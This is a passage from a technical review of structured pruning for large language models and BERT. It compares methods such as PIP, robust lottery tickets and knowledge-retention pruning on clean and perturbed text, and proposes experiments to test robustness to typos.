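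Kim did not test PIP, and the problem may be small for a model used as released, since the paired weights in eight public models were already close to balanced. But some quantization tools rescale weights in this way, so using one before PIP could change which layers are removed. The Taylor score in LLM-Pruner avoids this problem because it multiplies each gradient by its weight, and the changes that rescaling makes to the two cancel. The Taylor score also estimates the effect of removing a weight, which a gradient alone does not.

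### Results on clean benchmarks

The case for PIP therefore depends on how well it works. Cao and colleagues removed about 20% of the parameters from four Llama models and tested them on seven sets of questions with fixed answer options, giving no worked examples in the prompts. They compared PIP with ShortGPT, LLM-Pruner and SliceGPT, a width-pruning method that rotates the hidden states and then deletes some of their dimensions. The table gives average accuracy in percent and perplexity on the Penn Treebank.

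| Model | Accuracy: dense | PIP | SliceGPT | Perplexity: dense | PIP | ShortGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 65.6 | 53.5 | 46.0 | 10.6 | 56.3 | 67.9 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 65.0 | 53.1 | 47.3 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 44.6 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 71.4 | 62.5 | 55.2 | 8.2 | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 66.1 | 61.8 | 61.7 | 14.4 | 17.2 | 18.5 |

PIP has higher average accuracy than SliceGPT and lower perplexity than ShortGPT on all four models. Its accuracy is higher than ShortGPT's by 9.3 points on LLaMA2-13B, 2.7 on LLaMA3-70B and 3.4 on LLaMA2-70B. On LLaMA3-8B, ShortGPT scores slightly higher on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, but PIP scores 5.7 points higher on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

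On LLaMA2-70B, PIP and SliceGPT are effectively tied, with average scores 0.1 points apart. SliceGPT does better on four of the seven tests, and PIP matches its average mainly because of BoolQ, where PIP scores 80.7% and SliceGPT 70.1%. The dense model scores 76.6% on BoolQ, so pruning with PIP apparently improved its score on that test. Without BoolQ, SliceGPT would lead by 1.6 points.

Cao and colleagues report that PIP keeps more than 85% of the dense model's accuracy on average. This is true across the four models together, but the two smaller ones keep only about 82%. The loss looks much larger after subtracting the score expected from guessing, which averages about 36% across the seven tests. LLaMA3-8B falls from 30 points above chance to 18, and LLaMA2-13B does almost the same, so both keep only about 60% of their above-chance score. LLaMA3-70B keeps 75% and LLaMA2-70B keeps 86%.

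The damage grows quickly with heavier pruning. With 39% of its parameters removed, LLaMA2-13B has an average accuracy of 44.7% and a perplexity of 95.8. Cao and colleagues consider this level of pruning the best balance between quality and efficiency, although the model has lost more than two-thirds of its above-chance accuracy. Developers who need a model to read messy text should probably prune much less.

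The choice of norm also makes a large difference. The $L_1$ norm would be the closest match for $g$ because, like the theorem, it adds up absolute values. On LLaMA2-13B, however, PIP averaged 31.8% accuracy with the $L_1$ norm, which is worse than guessing, and 53.1% with the $L_2$ norm. The $L_1$ version started by removing the model's first layer. The experiments with Shortened LLaMA showed that early layers are often essential even on clean text, so this result suggests that PertImport doesn't reliably identify them.

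### What the perturbed view adds

Cao and colleagues tested which parts of PIP matter by switching off either the perturbed text or the recomputing of scores. The table gives LLaMA2-13B's perplexity on the Penn Treebank; the dense model's is 28.9.

| Parameters removed | Full PIP | Scores computed once | No perturbed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8% | 30.7 | 31.3 | 43.4 |
| 19.5% | 41.8 | 42.0 | 81.9 |
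| 29.2% | 53.3 | 67.4 | 99.8 |

Without the perturbed text, PIP's perplexity at 19.5% pruning is nearly twice as high. This is the best evidence that comparing two versions of a text helps PIP choose layers, but PIP without perturbed text is a weak baseline. Most of the apparent gain disappears when PIP is compared with ShortGPT, which doesn't use perturbed text either and has a perplexity of 44.6, only 2.8 above PIP's.

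The description of the ablation also doesn't specify which score replaced PertImport when there was no altered copy to compare. If it was the plain gradient norm, the result would count against the suspicion that PertImport mostly reflects the size of the gradients, but otherwise that suspicion remains open.

Recomputing the scores lowers perplexity by only 0.2 at 19.5% pruning, but by 14 at 29.2%. So although the theorem's assumption that removing one layer leaves the other gradients unchanged is false, it may be harmless for light pruning, at least for this model.

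The Penn Treebank is clean text, so the ablation shows only that perturbed text can help a pruned model with ordinary prose. That is useful, but it isn't what Cao and colleagues aimed for. The altered copies might help only because a second text makes the score less dependent on the first, in which case an unrelated clean passage might work just as well.

### How much the choice of layers varies

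A good score should pick roughly the same layers each time. PIP often doesn't. Using four calibration texts, Cao and colleagues pruned seven of LLaMA3-8B's 32 layers with each kind of edit. (They number the layers from zero.)

| Edit | Layers removed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 16, 22, 23, 25, 26, 30, 31 | 52.5% |
| Replace | 18, 19, 21, 22, 23, 27, 28 | 53.6% |
| Insert | 3, 18, 22, 23, 27, 28, 31 | 53.2% |

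Only layers 22 and 23 appear in all three sets. If PIP mostly selects layers from the second half of the network, this overlap is little more than would be expected by chance, since three random sets of seven layers drawn from layers 16 to 31 would share 1.3 layers on average. The three models nevertheless have almost the same accuracy.

Larger calibration sets don't settle which layers PIP removes either. Cao and colleagues tried between 2 and 64 texts, and LLaMA3-8B's average accuracy varied between 49.5% and 53.8% with no clear trend. They take this as a sign that PIP works well with very little data. But PIP removed eight layers from LLaMA2-13B using 8 texts and a completely different eight using 16, and the two pruned models scored 52.9% and 53.8% respectively.

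One explanation is that many sets of layers can be removed with about the same effect on clean tests, so it matters little which set the score picks. Another is that the score is mostly noise, and PIP does well because it usually avoids the first few layers. Both could be true. *The Structural Scalpel* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds weight to the second explanation by citing an earlier comparison of seven layer-pruning metrics, in which simply removing the last several layers did better than many complex scores.

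Similar accuracy isn't guaranteed, however. Cao and colleagues describe three runs on LLaMA3-8B in the same terms, with eight calibration texts, swapped characters and the $L_2$ norm, but the results are far apart:

| Where the run appears | Layers removed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of norms | 18, 19, 20, 22, 23, 28, 31 | 43.1% |
| Comparison of sample sizes | 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23, 28 | 53.1% |
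| Comparison of calibration sets | 23, 25, 26, 28, 29, 30, 31 | 55.1% |

The 12-point spread is larger than PIP's lead over SliceGPT on this model. The lowest of the three results is also below SliceGPT's 46.0% and LLM-Pruner's 49.5%. For comparison, *Accurate Sublayer Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports standard deviations of 0.05 to 1.29 points in the average accuracy of four other pruning methods.

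The score alone is unlikely to explain all of this. The first two runs removed the same layers, except that one removed layer 31 and the other layer 21. Removing layer 31 isn't disastrous in itself, since eight other runs removed it along with six more layers and still scored at least 49.5%. Benchmark noise can't explain the gap either, since the run with the "replace" edit removed the same seven layers as in the main results, and the two reported averages are 53.6% and 53.5%.

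PIQA is a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks. All three LLaMA3-8B models in the comparison of norms score 54–55% on it, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while every other model with seven layers removed scores 68–71%. Something else about that group of runs was probably different, such as how the models were loaded or tested. Anyone could check this without running PIP by deleting the two lists of layers from the public model and repeating the tests.

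However, an evaluation error wouldn't explain why runs with the same description remove different layers. The second and third runs both remove layers 23 and 28 but no other layers in common. Switching the calibration texts from WikiText-2 to Alpaca had a smaller effect, leaving six of the seven removed layers the same. The differences could come from different random samples of text or an unreported change in the threshold $\rho$. Rounding may also contribute, since the MoreauPruner experiments found that gradient-based scores can be sensitive to the number format.

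### No results on perturbed input

Besides the seven benchmarks and perplexity, Cao and colleagues show some text that the pruned models wrote. It is fluent, but it also comes from clean prompts. They tested neither invariance nor discrimination, and their theorem is about discrimination. There appears to be no later published test of PIP on perturbed input.

The only later comparison that includes PIP uses clean input, and its numbers are unusable. Lu and colleagues report that LLaMA3-70B keeps 83.66% of its performance when pruned with PIP and 91.05% when its last layers are removed. But apart from one extra test, the figures in PIP's row are identical to those they report elsewhere for removing the last layers of the much smaller LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct. The rows for the other four competing methods also repeat results from the smaller model, in two cases under another method's name. Someone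 probably copied the wrong block of numbers into the table.

PIP's scores on clean input don't show how well its pruned models handle perturbed input. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests 41 models on recognising what a user wants from a digital assistant. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean requests, at 71.8%, but it lost nearly nine times as many points to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did. Two pruned models with the same clean accuracy could also differ in how much they lose to typos.

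### An experiment that would fill the gap

The easiest first step is to rebuild the pruned versions of LLaMA3-8B from the published lists of layers and test them on clean and misspelled questions. Several of them have nearly the same clean accuracy, so a difference on misspelled text would be easy to interpret. The "insert" run removed layer 3, and the run with 32 calibration texts removed layers 5 and 10, while the main run removed nothing before layer 18. If models rebuild misspelled words in their early layers, as the studies of patching and word recovery suggest, the first two versions should have a larger excess loss than the main one.

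Testing PIP itself requires new pruning runs with suitable controls. Each method below would remove the same number of layers without recovery training:

| How to choose the layers | What the comparison with PIP would test |
|---|---|
| PertImport with ordinary typos | Whether the edits have to change the meaning |
| PertImport with an unrelated clean text as the second text | Whether perturbation matters at all |
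| Gradient norm on clean text | Whether a second text matters |
| Length of the gradient difference | Whether ignoring direction does harm |
| ShortGPT | Whether PIP beats a simple existing score |
| Last layers, with no score | Whether PIP beats no scoring at all |

Because PIP's choices vary so much, the researcher should run every method that uses calibration data on at least five different text samples. The researcher should also report the threshold $\rho$ or leave the filter out. Removing four layers as well as seven would help, because Cao and colleagues' LLaMA3-8B keeps an average accuracy of 60.5% with four layers gone, which leaves more room for typos to lower the score.

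The test questions need two kinds of edit, one to test invariance and one to test discrimination. Take the question "Where would you keep a goat?" with the options barn, harbour, oven and wallet. Changing the last letter gives "goar", a typo that should leave the answer as "barn". Changing the first letter gives "boat", which should change the answer to "harbour". Both edits replace one letter of the same word, so a difference between the results would come from the meaning, not the size of the edit. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses a related control, making random token changes at the same positions as changes selected using gradients. People would have to check the answers to both kinds of edited question, since some typos are ambiguous and some new words make no sense.

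For the ordinary typos, a researcher could use MulTypo, a program from *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) that imitates slips on real keyboard layouts. The typos should appear only in the question, because typos elsewhere in the prompt could make a pruned model lose points for not recognising the required answer format, even if it understood the question. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) perturbs only the question in MMLU and GSM8K, leaving the system prompt and the answer-format markers intact.

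The dense model has to be run on the same tests, because its loss from typos depends heavily on the set-up, as the conflicting MMLU results of Suresh and colleagues and of Kodavali and Singh suggest. Using a dense score from another study could introduce an error larger than the effect of pruning, and so create or hide an excess loss.

On the typo questions, the main result would be each pruned model's excess loss, both in points and as a share of its above-chance score. With 5,000 questions, the standard error of the excess loss would be about 1.3 points or less. Several misspelled copies of each question would also let us separate the effect of the wording from the difficulty of the question, as Romanou and colleagues do. For the goat-and-boat pairs, the best measure is the share of pairs in which the model gets both questions right. A model that always answers "barn" would score zero,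 and guessing would get both right about 6% of the time.

If Cao and colleagues' argument is sound, models pruned with PIP should get more of these pairs right than equally accurate models pruned in other ways. The argument does not imply a result for ordinary typos because, as with the typo neurons, a strong reaction could mean correction or confusion. Keeping the high-scoring layers might therefore lower the excess loss or raise it. If an unrelated clean text worked as well as an altered copy on both kinds of question, PIP would not need the perturbations.

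## Other ways to make pruning take varied input into account

PIP uses altered text to compute its importance score. Other methods can use it while learning which weights to keep, in the calibration data, or in recovery training. The methods with the best results on attacked text were all built for BERT, and most of them remove individual weights. The methods for large language models remove whole layers, heads or neurons, but their developers have tested them almost entirely on clean text.

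### Learning what to keep while under attack

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network contains a much smaller one, a "winning ticket", that reaches about the same accuracy when trained alone. Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for tickets in BERT that also resist attacks. They gave every weight in the attention heads and feed-forward neurons a mask, which is one if the weight stays and zero if it goes, and chose the masks by solving

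$$\min_{m}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta;\, m\odot\theta),\, y\big)\right] + \lambda\, \mathcal{R}(m)$$

Here $\theta$ are the weights of a fine-tuned BERT, and $m\odot\theta$ multiplies each weight by its mask. The inner step searches for the small change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer step searches for masks that keep the loss low despite this change. The term $\mathcal{R}(m)$ penalizes keeping many weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. During the search, the masks can take values between zero and one so that they can be optimized with gradients.

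The first term resembles the worst-case error defined earlier, but $\delta$ shifts the word vectors slightly instead of editing the text. Most such shifts don't turn one word into another, so training the masks against them only approximates training against real attacks.

After the search, Zheng and colleagues removed the weights with the lowest mask values, reset the rest to BERT's original pre-trained values, and fine-tuned the result in the ordinary way. The attacks therefore influence the final model only through which weights were kept, so the method is a good test of a pruning criterion.

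They attacked the models with TextFooler, BERT-Attack (which uses BERT to propose fluent substitutes) and TextBugger (which combines word swaps with misspellings). The table gives accuracy in percent on IMDB (film reviews), AG News (news topics) and SST-2. "Ordinary ticket" is a model of the same size chosen by weight magnitude, and FreeLB trains a dense model on perturbed word vectors.

| Test | Dense BERT | Dense BERT with FreeLB | Ordinary ticket | Robust ticket |
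|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (20% removed), clean | 94.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 7.8 | 22.6 | 3.6 | 55.2 |
| TextFooler | 12.2 | 27.2 | 7.2 | 55.6 |
| TextBugger | 25.8 | 36.0 | 16.0 | 57.6 |
| AG News (40% removed), clean | 94.7 | 95.2 | 93.7 | 94.9 |
| BERT-Attack | 3.8 | 10.8 | 2.5 | 12.1 |
| TextFooler | 14.9 | 24.3 | 11.0 | 28.5 |
| TextBugger | 41.5 | 51.7 | 36.8 | 53.4 |
| SST-2 (30% removed), clean | 92.0 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 90.9 |
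| BERT-Attack | 2.9 | 10.2 | 2.2 | 17.9 |
| TextFooler | 5.0 | 14.4 | 4.1 | 26.7 |
| TextBugger | 29.4 | 42.4 | 29.1 | 42.1 |

Under TextBugger, the attack closest to everyday typos, ordinary pruning shows an excess loss of 9.7 points on IMDB, 3.7 on AG News and 0.4 on SST-2. Removing a random fifth of the weights was worse, with a loss of one point on clean IMDB reviews and 17.4 points under TextBugger.

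The robust tickets beat ordinary tickets of equal size under every attack, by a large margin on IMDB. Most of this advantage comes from the adversarial objective. When Zheng and colleagues learned the masks without it, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 55.6% to 5.4% on IMDB, from 28.5% to 8.8% on AG News and from 26.7% to 3.5% on SST-2, while clean accuracy barely changed. So at least in BERT, a pruning criterion that uses perturbed input can produce a much more robust model than the same criterion without it.

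The comparison somewhat favours the robust tickets, because Zheng and colleagues tried removing between 10% and 90% of the weights and compared the two kinds of ticket at the size where the robust one did best. The robust tickets still did better at most other sizes, and lost their advantage only under very heavy pruning.

The gain may not require a smaller model. Zheng and colleagues also kept all of BERT's weights but gave those outside the ticket new random values before fine-tuning. On SST-2, with ten rounds of fine-tuning instead of three, this model reached 27.5% under TextFooler, slightly more than the ticket. Some of BERT's pre-trained values apparently make it easier to attack, and replacing them can work as well as removing them. On IMDB, however, the same method gave only 18.6%, far below the ticket's 55.6%.

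None of this is structured pruning. Zheng and colleagues removed scattered weights because that worked better than removing whole components. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (2022) is closer to what a developer of a smaller model would need, because it removes whole attention heads and feed-forward neurons from BERT. It also reports that the choice of components settles early in adversarial training, so the search can stop then and takes much less computation.

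### Keeping what the dense model knows

Li, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Pruning*, propose instead that a pruned model's robustness is proportional to the pre-trained knowledge it retains. Word-swapping attacks replace a word with a near-synonym, and a model resists them if it has learned that the two words mean nearly the same. If pruning destroys that knowledge, the model no longer relates the substitute to the original word. A good pruning criterion should then make each pruned layer behave as much like the original as possible.

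For a layer with weights $W$ and inputs $X$, they look for pruned weights $\hat{W}$ that minimise

$$\lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert^2$$

with at most $k$ weights left. They remove one weight $w_p$ at a time, always the one with the lowest cost

$$\frac{w_p^2}{[H^{-1}]_{pp}}, \qquad H = XX^{\top}$$

and adjust the remaining weights to compensate. A weight is cheap to remove if it is small, or if another input carries almost the same information. For example, if two inputs are nearly always equal, one weight can take over the other's work.

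Pruning errors normally accumulate, because each layer receives inputs that earlier layers have already distorted. Li and colleagues therefore refit each layer's weights to bring its output closer to the dense model's, then prune the layer using those distorted inputs. The procedure needs 256 to 1,024 calibration sentences and no retraining.

Li and colleagues use attacks when they prepare the dense model, before pruning. The pruning step itself has no adversarial objective. They fine-tune BERT several times with different settings, rank the resulting models by accuracy under attack, and average the weights of those that help. This alone raises the dense model's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 12.7% to 30.4% on SST-2.

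The next table compares pruned models that all keep 43 million of BERT's 85 million non-embedding parameters. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under TextFooler.

| Model | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BERT | 92.3 / 12.7 | 94.7 / 19.1 | 95.1 / 7.4 |
| Dense BERT, averaged | 91.4 / 30.4 | 94.4 / 48.5 | 95.2 / 44.4 |
| Magnitude pruning | 92.6 / 4.8 | 94.9 / 7.1 | 94.1 / 7.7 |
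| Magnitude pruning with FreeLB | 92.4 / 7.9 | 94.3 / 9.2 | 93.8 / 14.3 |
| Robust ticket | 90.5 / 24.8 | 94.8 / 28.8 | 93.2 / 31.5 |
| Early-bird ticket (heads and neurons) | 91.2 / 15.6 | 94.1 / 28.4 | 90.7 / 33.2 |
| Knowledge retention | 88.3 / 43.1 | 93.4 / 48.5 | 94.2 / 53.2 |

Scores from the two studies can't be compared directly. Dense BERT gets 12.7% on SST-2 under TextFooler in this table but only 5.0% in Zheng and colleagues' tests, so the attacks probably ran with different settings. Knowledge retention has by far the best accuracy under attack in the table, but its clean accuracy on SST-2 is two to four points lower than that of the other pruned models. Its lead under attack is larger after heavier pruning. With seven-eighths of the weights removed, it scores 37.6% under attack on SST-2, while the robust ticket scores 7.8%.

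These results are better evidence for the method than for the argument behind it. On SST-2 and IMDB, the pruned model is 12.7 and 8.8 points more robust, respectively, than the averaged dense model it is supposed to copy. If robustness came only from retained knowledge, a copy with half the weights could at best equal the original. Li and colleagues attribute the extra robustness to a regularising effect of pruning, but this second explanation could also account for some of the method's lead over competing methods.

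Knowledge retention might also lead partly because it skips retraining. Magnitude pruning started from the same averaged model, then retrained it, and ended up less robust than ordinary dense BERT. Xu and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning after removing heads lowered accuracy under attack. Pruning the averaged model by magnitude without retraining would show how much the pruning criterion itself contributes.

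Li and colleagues also measured how far each pruned model's sentence representations lie from the dense model's. For attacked sentences at the last layer, the distance was 0.03 with their method and 0.69 with magnitude pruning and adversarial training. But their method directly minimises such differences, so one would expect a small distance even if it didn't preserve knowledge of word meanings. Testing the pruned models on synonyms would measure that knowledge more directly.

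Li and colleagues' main method removes single weights, so it is not structured pruning. They also test a version that keeps 32 of every 64 neighbouring weights, and it scores about the same under attack. They call this version structured, but it is semi-structured. They also doubt that the method is practical for models with billions of parameters, because the computation it needs grows with the cube of a layer's input size.

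The early-bird ticket is the only structured model in the table. It does much better under attack than a magnitude-pruned model of the same size, and on two of the three datasets it roughly matches the robust ticket. Under TextBugger it is slightly ahead of the robust ticket on all three, for example by 36.7% to 35.6% on SST-2. Removing whole heads and neurons therefore doesn't have to reduce robustness more than removing scattered weights does. The table doesn't include a second structured model of the same size, with components chosen on clean text and the same training afterwards, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from choosing the right heads and neurons.

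### More than one kind of calibration text

For large language models, most work on varied input has focused on calibration data. *GPrune-LLM* starts from the finding, described earlier, that switching the calibration text from Wikipedia articles to newspaper text changes the ranking of some neurons much more than others. Liu, Saxena and colleagues argue that ranking all neurons together is therefore unfair, because it favors neurons that happen to be very active on the calibration text over neurons that are more widely useful.

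Their method has three steps:

1. Group the feed-forward neurons in each layer so that neurons with similar weights and similar rank drift compete only with one another.
2. Find the groups that drift a lot and have low scores on the main dataset. Score each of these on whichever dataset ranks its neurons more consistently from one random sample to the next.
3. Learn how much of each group to prune, subject to a fixed total.

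The method builds on an existing score. The table gives LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on seven clean tests. The dense model scores 62.9%, and guessing would give about 36%. FLAP is a width-pruning method that scores components by how much their activations fluctuate, and FANG is a related method described below.

| Share of the model kept | FLAP | GPrune-LLM with FLAP's score | FANG | GPrune-LLM with FANG's score |
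|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.1 | 60.3 |
| 70% | 52.0 | 55.2 | 56.8 | 56.9 |
| 50% | 41.5 | 46.4 | 45.7 | 47.2 |

At 50%, the score above chance rises from about 6 points with FLAP to 11, though both models have lost most of their ability. At 80%, more than half of the gain over FLAP comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which FLAP scores 52.5%. The gains over FANG are small except under heavy pruning.

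Adding misspelled passages to the calibration set might help a pruned model cope with typos. In a control experiment, Liu, Saxena and colleagues tested a similar approach with newspaper text, either pooling it with the Wikipedia articles or averaging the two sets of scores or ranks. The pruned model predicted newspaper text better, with perplexity falling from 154 to as low as 114, but its average accuracy fell from 45.7% to between 42.0% and 42.8%. Evidently, adding a second kind of text can make the choice of neurons worse overall. Misspelled copies of the same articles might do less harm, since they would keep the topic and style.

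GPrune-LLM could use misspelled copies as its second dataset, but the result is hard to predict. With half the model removed, it kept 34.9% of the neurons in the least stable fifth of groups, while FLAP kept 43.7%. It kept more neurons than FLAP in the other groups. If the neurons that respond to typos changed rank most between the clean and misspelled copies, they would fall into the unstable groups, and GPrune-LLM might remove more of them. Removing them could help or harm, because it is unclear whether they correct typos.

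Yu, An and colleagues (2026) describe FANG, a method that uses the variety within a single dataset, in *Improving Generalization in LLM Structured Pruning via Function-Aware Neuron Grouping*. They sort the tokens of Wikipedia articles into seven clusters by their hidden states, and assign each neuron to the cluster whose tokens it affects most. They then prune each group of neurons separately, giving more weight to the tokens of its own cluster and of similar ones. Neurons that matter to several clusters form an eighth group, which is not pruned. FANG removes fewer neurons from layers that change the hidden state more, measured in the same way as Block Influence.

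With 30% of LLaMA2-7B removed, FANG raised average accuracy on clean tests from 50.9% to 59.4% when combined with FLAP, and from 57.9% to 59.8% when combined with OBC, a structured relative of the method that Li and colleagues use. (Yu and colleagues ran OBC on a model with 70 billion parameters, so this approach to copying a layer's output can scale when it removes neurons instead of single weights.)

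Grouping by function contributes little to the gain. In the OBC version, pruning layers by different amounts added 1.3 points, protecting the shared neurons added 0.5, and pruning by function added 0.2. Yu and colleagues also found that calibrating on Alpaca's instructions, without any grouping, gave slightly higher accuracy than FANG (60.4%), although perplexity rose from 7.2 to 10.2. FANG also can't form a cluster for misspelled words unless the calibration text contains enough of them, and edited Wikipedia articles don't.

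Both studies compare pruning criteria at equal model size, but on clean benchmarks. Changing the dataset is also different from perturbing an input. A perturbed text has an original to compare it with, so a tester can check whether the model's output stays the same when it should (invariance) or changes when it should (discrimination). A Wikipedia article and a news story can't be compared in this way. A pruned model could do equally well on both and still fail to read "thakns" as "thanks". The same applies to *DRPruning* (2024), which gives more weight to the domains where a model is doing worst during structured pruning and recovery training. Its name refers to "distributionally robust" optimisation, which here means robustness to differences between domains.

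### Averaging over combinations of layers

*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* varies the network instead of the text. Recomputing the scores after each removal, as SLEB does, can still miss the best combination of layers. In one example, removing layer 27 alone harmed a model least, followed by layer 10 and then layer 11. Recomputing selects layers 27 and 10, which gives a perplexity of 15.45, but the best pair to remove is 10 and 11, which gives 15.43.

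The method treats layers as players in a team. If $u(S)$ measures how well the model works with only the layers in $S$, then layer $i$ contributes

$$\Delta_i(S) = u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)$$

when it joins them. Its Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit in game theory, is a weighted average of this contribution over all the sets it could join. A 32-layer model has more than four billion sets of layers, so the method estimates the values:

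1. Build 8,000 pruned versions of the model with random sets of 18 to 30 layers, and score each by the dense model's perplexity divided by its own. A version with twice the perplexity scores 0.5.
2. Train a very small network to predict this score from the list of layers. For new sets of similar size, its predictions explain about 94% of the variation.
3. Use the small network to estimate each layer's average contribution over 80,000 sets, and remove the layers that contribute least.

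The whole process takes about half an hour on one GPU. With six layers of LLaMA-2-7B removed, perplexity on WikiText-2 was 18.9, compared with 19.5 for SLEB and 36.4 for ShortGPT. The method accounts for interactions between layers on average, but it ranks the layers only once and doesn't search for the best set to remove.

The choice does not depend on perturbed text, since all the perplexities are computed on ten clean excerpts from BookCorpus. The claim about robustness is based on a later test on ANLI, a harder benchmark related to MNLI, which compared models of about the same size pruned by different methods. The new method had the highest average accuracy and led in two of ANLI's three rounds, with 36.7% in round 1 and 36.6% in round 3.

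Those scores are barely better than guessing, which gives about 33%, as on MNLI. With 1,000 test questions in the first round, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so 36.7% is a little over two standard errors above chance. Differences between methods that all score near this level would be weak evidence about robustness. The paper also gives no score for the dense model, which might do little better without worked examples.

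ANLI is also unsuitable for testing robustness to typos or rewording. People wrote its questions from scratch to fool a language model, often by requiring careful inference or knowledge of the world, and the language is mostly normal. The questions have no easier originals to compare them with, so even much higher scores couldn't be used to calculate an excess loss. The comparison is at equal size, but it measures performance on hard questions.

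The choice of layers is more encouraging, because the method keeps layers 0 to 7 even when it removes 12 of LLaMA-2-7B's 32 layers. This should help with misspelled words if models reassemble them early, as the patching and word recovery results suggest. But SLEB removes no layers before layer 7, and ShortGPT removes none before layer 19, so neither would be at an obvious disadvantage.

### Recovery training on noisy text

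Finally, perturbed text could be used in training after pruning, but there appears to be no published test of this in a pruned large language model. *PASER* (2025) selects training data to restore the abilities that a model lost in pruning, and reports that LLaMA3-8B regained 99.56% of its original reasoning performance. *PASER* uses "robustness" to mean that the selection works for several different models. Yang and colleagues found gains on altered prompts with Flab-Pruner, but only after training on new exercises, not altered ones.

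The closest evidence again comes from BERT and is discouraging. In Li and colleagues' experiments, FreeLB raised a dense BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 16 points on SST-2, 19 on AG News and 29 on IMDB. When added to magnitude pruning, it raised accuracy by only 3, 2 and 7 points. They suspect that pruning had already destroyed too much knowledge, and that FreeLB's small shifts in word vectors imitate swapped words poorly. The second reason can't explain the difference by itself, because it also applies to the dense model.

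The robust tickets, whose weights were chosen using attacks and then trained on clean data, did far better than these models at the same size, scoring 24.8% under attack on SST-2 compared with 7.9%. They also started from a different version of BERT, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it suggests that introducing perturbed text only after pruning may be too late.

That might not hold for a large language model, which has seen many typos in its original training and may only need to relearn how to handle them. One approach would be to adapt distillation so that the dense model reads a clean passage $x$ while the pruned model reads a misspelled copy $x'$. Training would then minimise

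$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{dense}}(\cdot \mid x)\ \Vert\ p_{\text{pruned}}(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

on the text that follows the misspelled part. The pruned model would learn to continue a damaged passage as the dense model continues the intact one. The typos would have to leave the meaning clear, since training on edits like "host" to "ghost" would teach the model to ignore real differences.

Noisy training can also harm a model. The adapters that Labiosa and colleagues trained on noisy maths problems mostly made dense models worse on both clean and noisy problems. A test of noisy training on a pruned model would therefore need a second copy of that model, trained for just as long on clean text. It would also need a dense model trained on the same data as the pruned one, a control that the Flab-Pruner experiments lacked.
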